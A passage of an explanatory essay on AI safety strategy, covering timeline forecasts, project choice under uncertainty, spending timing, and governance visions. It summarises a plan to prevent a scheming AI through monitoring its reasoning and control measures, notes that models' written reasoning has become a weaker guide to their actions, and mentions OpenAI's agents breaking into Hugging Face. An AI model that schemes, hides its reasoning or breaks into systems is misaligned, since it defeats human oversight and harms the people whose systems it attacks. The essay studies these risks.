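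Ord thinks governments and the public do far too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already specialise in AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. Tsvi agrees about the specialists, arguing in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that the field fairly strongly overemphasises plans that help only if AI arrives in under ten years. Ord thinks anyone who takes longer timelines seriously should spend less time on the daily news about which company is ahead, and be slower to compromise their values to please whoever runs those companies today.

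### The forecasts of November 2026

The figures that Ord quoted from Kokotajlo are now out of date. Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast several milestones, starting with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for the same milestone, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they can:

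| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three months later they moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from the report that AI is now making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4 percent. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI, is harder to reach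 than the Automated Coder. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 27 percent chance that a close equivalent, the milestone Ord cited, would arrive by 2028.

They reached the new date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July to September 2027. Extrapolating the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027, or somewhat later if those histories must also match the slower pace of last May. Most of these methods rely on data about one company over a few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group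 also could not establish why its August model had been so wrong. That error gave it good reason to move its median, but less reason to be confident in the new one.

Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration all along. He considers a plan bad if it depends on the crucial events happening after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they do.

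The record of past forecasts is another reason to keep a fallback. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all underestimated it, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Yet in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. By November, they estimated that AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

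Individual forecasters have changed their timelines just as much. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2024) put the median for AI able to do 95 percent of remote work at the end of 2027. In February 2026, Jurkovic moved it to the end of 2029 because the results of 2025 had fallen somewhat short of expectations. By November, according to an added note, it was back to about the end of 2027. Someone who followed each update might have dropped a two-year project in 2024, restarted it in the spring of 2026 and dropped it again that autumn.

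### A one-year and a six-year project

A hypothetical example shows how much a change in timelines should matter. A one-year project would do 10 units of good and a six-year project would do 40, but neither would do any good unless it finished before transformative AI arrived.

| Forecast | Chance AI arrives within 1 year | Within 6 years | One-year project | Six-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
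| Before the change | 5% | 40% | 9.5 | 24 |
| After the change | 35% | 85% | 6.5 | 6 |
| Equal weight on both | 20% | 62.5% | 8 | 15 |
| After the change, with a 20% chance that a slowdown restores the old dates | 29% | 76% | 7.1 | 9.6 |

Before the change, the six-year project is clearly the better choice. It is four times as good as the short one, and 1.6 times would have been enough. After the change it would have to be 4.3 times as good, so the short project becomes the better choice by a small margin. A person's best long project may well be more than 4.3 times as good as their best short one, so the new forecast rules out only mediocre long projects.

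The third row is for a planner who finds the new forecast plausible but does not fully trust it, and the long project still comes out well ahead. The fourth row adds the chance of a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project forecasts what happens if nobody deliberately slows down, but a planner has to account for the possibility that someone will. In a comment on the 2024 post, Jurkovic put superintelligence as late as mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. In this example, a one-in-five chance of a successful slowdown is enough to put the long project ahead again.

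People can also redesign projects to deliver some of their value sooner. If the six-year project produced 8 of its 40 units after two years, and the chance of AI arriving within those two years were 55 percent, its expected value under the new forecast would rise from 6 to 8.4. A doctoral student can publish each chapter as it is finished, and an author can release the main argument as essays before the book. If the chance of transformative AI within five years were 70 percent, Ord's second book would keep only 30 percent of its value, but the essays would keep most of theirs.

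### Plans for the short case

People who expect AI very soon also need to decide what to do first. In early 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* what he would tell a company that expected AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and would follow his plan, but would accept no more than three months' delay. He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no major treaties and only improved versions of existing tools. On those assumptions he set two minimum goals:

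1. Nobody can steal the model's weights or the company's research secrets, and the model cannot copy itself out.
2. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not successfully scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing aims of its own without being caught or stopped.

The first comes before everything else because safety methods don't help if someone steals a copy of the model and runs it without them. The second matters because this AI would do most of the later safety work, perhaps completing a century's worth of human research in under a year.

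To reach the second goal, Hobbhahn would first try to keep models reasoning in readable words that reflect what they are doing. He would accept double the running cost for this in ordinary use and up to five times where the stakes are high. As long as this works, the main defence is to monitor that reasoning and the models' actions closely. If it stops working, the main defence is control, which means arranging a model's work so that it can't do serious damage even if it is scheming. Models' written reasoning has since become a weaker guide to what they are doing, so companies should already be moving towards control.

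He compares the plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, and admits that parts of it conflict. A company that refuses a delay of more than three months may also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning. Still, the plan is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to stop.

For shorter timelines, by contrast, Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment during takeoff, only a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic therefore recommends that people without technical skills persuade the companies to slow down without waiting for government, or lobby California for a law or executive order. Lobbying Washington would become promising mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Jurkovic recommends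 that technical people outside the companies measure how far AI has automated research and how companies use their computing power, because a pause would require both measurements. Jurkovic also wants some people to keep working on alignment and control in case there is no pause.

Jurkovic believes that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on projects that will not produce results in time. That may be true, but a volunteer should still compare how much they would add to a campaign's chance of success with what a slower project would achieve if AI takes longer to arrive. If everyone moved to the three campaigns, nobody would be ready for AI arriving in 2032.

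### Why students, insiders and funders should respond differently

Three people who agree on every forecast can still have good reason to do different things, because their leverage differs. In this invented example, AI arrives either within two years or later. The last two columns show probability times leverage for the early and late scenarios, respectively.

| | Leverage if early | Leverage if late | With a 20% chance of early arrival | With a 60% chance |
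|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 and 4.0 | 0.12 and 2.0 |
| Company insider | 5 | 3 | 1.0 and 2.4 | 3.0 and 1.2 |
| Funder | 2 | 6 | 0.4 and 4.8 | 1.2 and 2.4 |

If early arrival becomes three times as likely, only the insider should switch. The student can do so little in two years that even a large rise in the probability of early arrival hardly matters. Still, a degree that looked three times as valuable as the alternatives may now look only slightly better.

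Students can sometimes raise their early leverage by skipping steps. The 2024 post advises anyone planning to do one thing as preparation for another to consider trying the second right away, for example by applying directly to an AI company instead of first spending a year at an unimportant one. Applying takes little effort, but leaving university could reduce a student's late leverage. If leaving raised early leverage from 0.2 to 1 but lowered late leverage from 5 to 3, it would be worthwhile only if early arrival were more than about 71 percent likely. Few forecasters are that confident about the next two years, and a student who takes a semester off to work on a campaign gets some of the benefit without giving up the degree.

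Insiders have the opposite problem, because much of their influence is temporary. Someone who can improve the monitoring of next spring's model, or give outside evaluators better access to it, may have no such influence in 2035, when another company or a government could be in charge. Both of Hobbhahn's minimum goals are also tasks for people inside the companies. An insider planning to spend the next two years on a theoretical project should probably postpone it.

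### When to spend the money

Funders can change direction faster than either, but they also have to decide how much to spend now. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer (2022) is the best-known attempt to work this out. In their model, money earns a return until funders spend it, spending builds up research and influence, and AI arrives at an uncertain date. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35 percent. Timelines and the amount of money have changed so much since then that these figures are now mainly of historical interest, but funders still have to weigh spending now against investing to spend later.

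A simpler version fits on one line. Keeping a dollar for another year is worthwhile if

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) × *g* > 1

where *r* is the return on the investment, *h* is the chance that AI arrives during the year, and *g* is how useful a dollar will be next year compared with now. With a 10 percent return, a 5 percent chance of arrival and no change in usefulness, the result is 1.045, and waiting is slightly better. Raise the chance of arrival to 35 percent and the result falls to 0.715, so the funder should spend. But if funders could hire AI systems to do safety research next year, and this made each dollar 60 percent more useful, the result would be 1.14 and waiting would win again. Forethought expects something like this on longer timelines, with a slow enough takeoff. Unlike human staff, AI workers need no recruiting, and a funder could pay for as many as it could afford.

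A funder therefore cannot set a spending rate from a forecast alone. In a very fast takeoff, money may stop mattering only weeks after the first useful AI researchers appear, and a foundation that needs three months to approve a grant would act too late. Funders who want to wait for cheap AI labour should at least agree beforehand on what they would buy.

Where the money is invested matters too. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that many of the field's funders depend heavily on the value of AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on the draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher, if anything. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in such a world.

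Forethought's reasoning suggests that money for AI safety would be more useful after a crash in AI shares. A crash would probably mean that AI is progressing more slowly than investors hoped, which would leave more time to spend the money well. Funders who hold mostly AI shares will be richest if AI arrives in 2027, when they can't spend the money fast enough, and poorest if it arrives in 2035, when they would have time to use it. Selling some of those shares now would leave them with less money in the first case and more in the second.

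## Choosing among interventions when experts disagree about what success requires

Two people who agree about timelines can still disagree about whether a project helps. Someone who thinks the world will be safest if one democratic government is far ahead in AI will want a longer American lead over China. Someone who wants the two countries to keep each other in check will see a longer lead as dangerous, because a government that is falling behind may do something desperate. Applying the expected-value formula carefully will not resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about whether a longer lead is a benefit or a harm. They hold different strategic visions, and a large part of choosing an intervention is deciding how much to trust each one.

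### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict where AI is going, so strategists should also test their plans against several possible futures. Convergence Analysis defines a "theory of victory" as an end state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, together with a strategy for reaching it that works across a range of scenarios. This is stricter than the common usage, in which the term often just means a strategic vision.

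A theory of victory needs an end state that lasts at least long enough for people to plan their future carefully, and a strategy that specifies actions for somebody to take. Hoping that AI progress hits a technical wall does not qualify. The strategy may specify different actions for different cases, such as pressing for a halt if alignment turns out to be very hard and for shared safety rules if it doesn't. Most strategic visions are incomplete by this standard. For instance, a plan for the United States to win the AI race also needs to cover the case in which nobody can control what the winner builds.

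The disagreement is not new. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* sorted views on long-term governance into 15 perspectives, each with its own assumptions and theory of victory. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found the field more split than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted some version of the view that misaligned AI will take over, while two rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a collapse of human institutions. When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, some criticized its support for the leading AI companies and others criticized its calls for a pause. A few thought people in AI safety spend too much time on theories of impact.

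Seventeen interviews can show that experts disagree, but not how common each view is. McLean chose interviewees partly for their differing opinions and partly because he could reach them. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available, so the people most likely to favour a halt are missing.

### Nine strategic visions

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares how nine visions would deal with takeover by misaligned AI, war between countries competing over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. The visions differ in how much governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes and how the great powers treat one another. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, a unit of an AI governance course, maps visions along two axes, private versus government control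 and centralised versus distributed development.

Delaney and colleagues rate each vision red, yellow or green on each of the three risks and on feasibility, and they call these ratings subjective. A low feasibility rating need not rule a vision out, because extra effort might raise its chances, but a vision with no route to adoption is a poor guide to action even if it would remove every risk. Reducing one risk can also increase another. If a country moves all its AI development into one closely guarded project, no careless domestic competitor can lose control of a model, but whoever runs the project gains enormous power, and a rival country may attack the project.

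Other authors describe individual visions in more detail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four: a light-touch world much like today's, an American national project, a world in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI, and an international halt. They work at MIRI and favour the halt. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a project run by several democracies. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, discuss "defensive acceleration", a proposal by the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin to concentrate on technologies that favour defenders. The last two columns of this table follow from how each vision would work.

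| Vision | What has to be true | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Light touch | Companies can keep their systems under control without much regulation | They race, and one of them loses control |
| National project | One country gets far enough ahead to be careful | A rival attacks, or the project's leaders seize power |
| Project run by several democracies | Allies agree quickly and share control | It moves too slowly, or nobody can hold it to account |
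| Threat of sabotage | States can see and disrupt a rival's project | A government misreads the signs and starts a war |
| Defensive acceleration | Defences spread faster than attacks improve | Attackers find the one gap that matters |
| International halt | Inspectors can detect cheating, and governments respond | A secret project succeeds, or the enforcers entrench themselves |

### The questions that divide them

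Many of these disagreements stem from questions about how the world works, which Delaney and colleagues call cruxes. Their examples are how fast AI will progress and how much it will transform geopolitics.

The difficulty of alignment matters at least as much. The harder alignment is, the stronger the case for a halt over any vision that depends on being first. If it is easy, the people who control obedient AI become the greater danger. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. That is close to the 20 to 25 percent implied by Mia's estimates for a slightly smaller group. The two estimates aren't independent, since Forethought's newsletter published the newer one and both rest largely on intuition.

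Fast progress makes being first more important. Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, argues that a dominant country needs either a large lead or AI that is easy to control, so that it has time to make its systems safe before using them. A fast takeoff could turn a small lead into a decisive one, but it would leave less time for safety checks, so the conditions that help a country dominate may make its AI harder to control. Forethought thinks the first project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion is large enough. It therefore tentatively prefers a project led by a coalition of democratic governments to one run by a company or a single state.

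If progress is slow, no project is likely to get far ahead of the others, and ordinary regulation has time to work. Similarly, governments that expect AI to change military power only gradually have less reason to race, and much less reason to bomb a data centre.

### Goals that depend on the vision

Better security at AI companies is desirable in almost all of the nine visions, according to Delaney and colleagues. It protects a national lead from theft, and during a halt it keeps stolen models from running where inspectors can't see them. Even in a light-touch world, it makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and remove its safeguards. The most likely exception is a world whose stability depends on threats of sabotage. If one country's project became impossible to hack, its rivals might strike early or use missiles.

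A larger American lead is less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. Even for someone who cares about only one risk, it can help in some ways and hurt in others. In nonplus's estimates, the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. A longer American lead makes the first less likely, but it could give an American president and a company more power to misuse. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government.

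How the lead grows also matters. In a ranking of neglected projects for Rethink Priorities, Dickens observes that people who want to slow AI and people who want to preserve America's lead can both welcome slower Chinese development. They would disagree about speeding up American development. But Dickens expects that slowing China through further export controls would raise international tensions, which would make an agreement harder.

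Some goals that look robust are disputed by people with a different vision of success. Winter and Bullock call recruiting and keeping talented staff the most important factor in preparing governments for AI. Dickens thinks generic efforts to build government expertise are probably harmful, because officials who learn how important AI is may decide to race, and because many of the available experts come from AI companies. Hiring people who understand loss of control, with rules against conflicts of interest, would answer much of that objection. A detailed goal is therefore easier to test for robustness than a slogan such as "more expertise".

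How robust a policy looks also depends on which futures it is tested against and what the tester wants to achieve. CFG's *AI preparedness* proposes twenty policies for Europe that perform well in all five of the think tank's scenarios. One of its three aims is to build Europe's capacity to compete, which may well strengthen Europe in every scenario. But someone who wants a worldwide halt could count another strong competitor as a harm in all five.

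When a goal's value is this unclear, it may be better to improve each possible outcome than to push for one of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western development into one project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Because this conclusion is very uncertain, the paper recommends work that helps whether there is one project or several, and rules that would avoid the worst features of either.

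### Three projects under three visions

An invented example shows how much the vision can matter. A funder can pay for better security at AI companies, a campaign for a longer American lead, or research on verifying an international halt. Each score is the number of microdooms the project would avert if the vision at the top of the column is right about what success requires. A negative score means the project adds risk.

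| Project | National lead | International halt | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Longer American lead | 60 | −30 | 0 |
| Verification | −5 | 70 | 5 |

The first three rows of the next table weight these scores by the probability the funder gives each vision, in the same order as above.

| Rule | Security | Longer lead | Verification | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 17 | 30 | 12 | Longer lead |
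| Expected value with equal weights | 15 | 10 | 23.3 | Verification |
| Expected value with weights of 20%, 10% and 70% | 12.5 | 9 | 9.5 | Security |
| Least bad worst case | 10 | −30 | −5 | Security |

So three funders who agree on every score can each choose a different project. If the other two visions are equally likely, the best choice switches from the longer lead to verification once the probability of the halt passes about 23 percent. Nobody can estimate that probability to within a few points. But near the switch, the three projects are within about 1.2 microdooms of one another, so a small error in the weights makes little difference to the expected impact.

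Choosing the project with the least bad worst case requires no weights, but it lets an unlikely vision determine the choice. Suppose the funder adds the threat of sabotage as a fourth vision, and security scores −1 there. All three projects then have a negative worst case, so a funder following this rule would do nothing, even if the new vision has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. A funder who fears a bad outcome could instead split the money. With equal weights, and assuming that half the money buys half the effect, dividing it between security and verification averts 19.2 microdooms on average instead of 23.3, but raises the worst result from −5 to 7.5.

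Learning which vision is right before choosing would be worth even more. With equal weights, the funder would then get 60, 70 or 10, an average of 46.7, which is twice what the best choice made now would give. This is a good reason to keep options open, provided the funder can learn which vision is right before those options disappear.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock apply this reasoning to governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. Their case has four assumptions:

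1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage its risks and benefits.
3. A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions to govern it will take years to build, so governments can't wait until it exists.

They recommend reporting and transparency rules, audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security and faster hiring. Most of these would place little burden on companies. By their account, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want rules that an agency can update. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but a few months later the Chinese company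 DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

The strategy is "radical" because it would have governments devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. Its proponents argue that even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify the resources many times over. This argument works better for money than for political capital. A legislature that passes one AI law a year has to choose among measures, and the 5 percent argument would support dozens of them.

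The approach also depends on governments recognising the danger in time. If the AI Futures Project is right about how soon AI could outperform the best human researchers, a new agency might still be recruiting when the critical months begin. Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules should support these measures anyway while they campaign for more. That seems right, since a government would also need informed inspectors to enforce a halt. A mild law might satisfy legislators and stall a stronger one, but Dickens found in a brief review of history that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not.

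A government could also abuse its new capacity. Winter and Bullock therefore leave wider emergency powers off their list, although a sudden loss of control might call for them. They would also limit officials to AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Both choices restrict what a government can do in an emergency in order to lower the risk of a coup, so policymakers who want to keep their options open still have to rule out those they consider too dangerous.

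### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also want to avoid relying on one defence. They expect AI to transform society but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They would then ask how regulators could make trials faster, rather than conclude that AI will change little.

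Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles and with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. The first group includes many AI executives and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues prefer a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, such as a hospital's ability to keep treating patients when its computers fail.

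Resilience is attractive under uncertainty because measures such as a hospital's backup system work whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a misaligned AI. It also doesn't require anyone to restrict access to powerful models, which matters to Kapoor and colleagues because they expect such models to remain widely available. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, set out an earlier version of their view. BlueDot observes that the essay's policies are close to those of Radical Optionality, despite a very different forecast. Such agreement is better evidence that a policy is robust than agreement among people who already share a vision.

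How much protection resilience gives depends on whether the bottlenecks persist. Kapoor and colleagues cite tests in which expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that leading AI agents produced in open-ended research. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast concerned well-specified tasks, so both results can be true. But slow adoption delays AI's benefits more than its attacks. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the attack did not depend on Hugging Face adopting anything. This makes stronger defences more urgent, but it also makes slow institutions a less reliable source of safety. Resilience can speed up recovery, but recovery would be impossible if misaligned AI gained lasting control.

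### Building a portfolio

A funder who supports several projects has to consider how they affect one another. Dickens thinks past petitions about AI risk helped but sees little value in another, because each new one adds less. Similarly, two groups that brief the same senator with the same message are substitutes, so the second achieves less because the first exists.

Other projects are complements, which need each other to succeed. A law requires a sound policy idea, a usable draft and a politician willing to push it through. If the chances of having these are 80, 10 and 50 percent, each given the ones before it, the law has a 4 percent chance. Raising the first to 90 percent raises the law's chance to 4.5 percent, while raising the second to 20 percent doubles it to 8 percent. This is Dickens's case for paying people to write bills when there is already plenty of policy research. The argument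 fails if the numbers are wrong, and a funder should ask politicians whether a missing draft is what stops them before paying for one.

Projects can also fail together. Dickens believes that every major alignment plan relies on AI systems to help solve alignment. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that this approach can work at all, and that if it can, each plan independently has a 60 percent chance of success. Each plan then has a 30 percent chance overall, and the chance that at least one of two plans succeeds is 42 percent. Adding a third plan of the same kind raises that to 46.8 percent. Adding instead a plan that doesn't rely on AI's help raises it to 47.8 percent, even if that plan has only a 10 percent chance of success, because it can succeed when all the others fail. However, Dickens doubts that a satisfactory plan without AI's help exists, and would not spend much charitable money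 looking for one.

Small donors don't need a balanced portfolio of their own. A $1,000 donation hardly changes how much good the next dollar would do at any project, so it makes sense to give all of it to the project that the rest of the field has most underfunded. A foundation with $100 million would soon exhaust the best opportunities in one area, so it has to spread its money across several.

A person choosing a career usually has to pick one intervention, and personal fit can matter more than the choice of vision. With equal weights in the example above, verification averts 23.3 microdooms and security averts 15. An engineer who would be twice as productive as the typical worker in security, but typical in verification, would avert 30 by choosing security.

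### A published ranking

Dickens's ranking is an example of making these choices in practice. Dickens first narrowed the field to two areas, advocacy about existential risk and making transformative AI go well for animals. The ranking gives each project's theory of change, any organisations already working on it, and arguments for and against it. Dickens then chose four top projects without putting them in order: talking to policymakers about existential risk, writing legislation, persuading companies to train models that treat animals better, and developing plans for animal welfare after transformative AI.

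The case for the two policy projects rests mainly on neglect and short timelines. Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three times as many AI governance researchers as advocates, and argues that research takes too long to produce results if AI arrives soon. A reader can dispute either point and still accept the method. For example, the three-to-one ratio would be about right if a typical law needed three researchers for every advocate.

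Much of the result came from the first step, in which Dickens left out technical safety research because it receives more money and others are better placed to find its neglected parts. The lack of an alignment project in the top four therefore doesn't show that Dickens judged one to be worse than the winners. Dickens spent three months on the work, had no background in policy and gave some topics only an hour.

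Some of the comparisons also depend on invented inputs. In one toy model, a discussion website makes ten kinds of safety work 20 percent better. If each kind produces one unit of good, the website adds two units. Dickens assumed that well-directed policy work produces five units, so it ranks higher than the website, but it would rank lower if the assumed figure were 1.5.

Visions of success affect this ranking too. Dickens thinks a moratorium on frontier AI would be the best outcome but says none of the top projects depends on that belief. That claim is more convincing for writing legislation than for warning officials, since a lawyer can draft a reporting rule as easily as a ban, while warnings can encourage an AI race. Dickens therefore advises advocates to stress that misaligned AI would be dangerous whoever built it. Dickens expects that at least one or two projects outside the top four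 belong among them, but doesn't know which.
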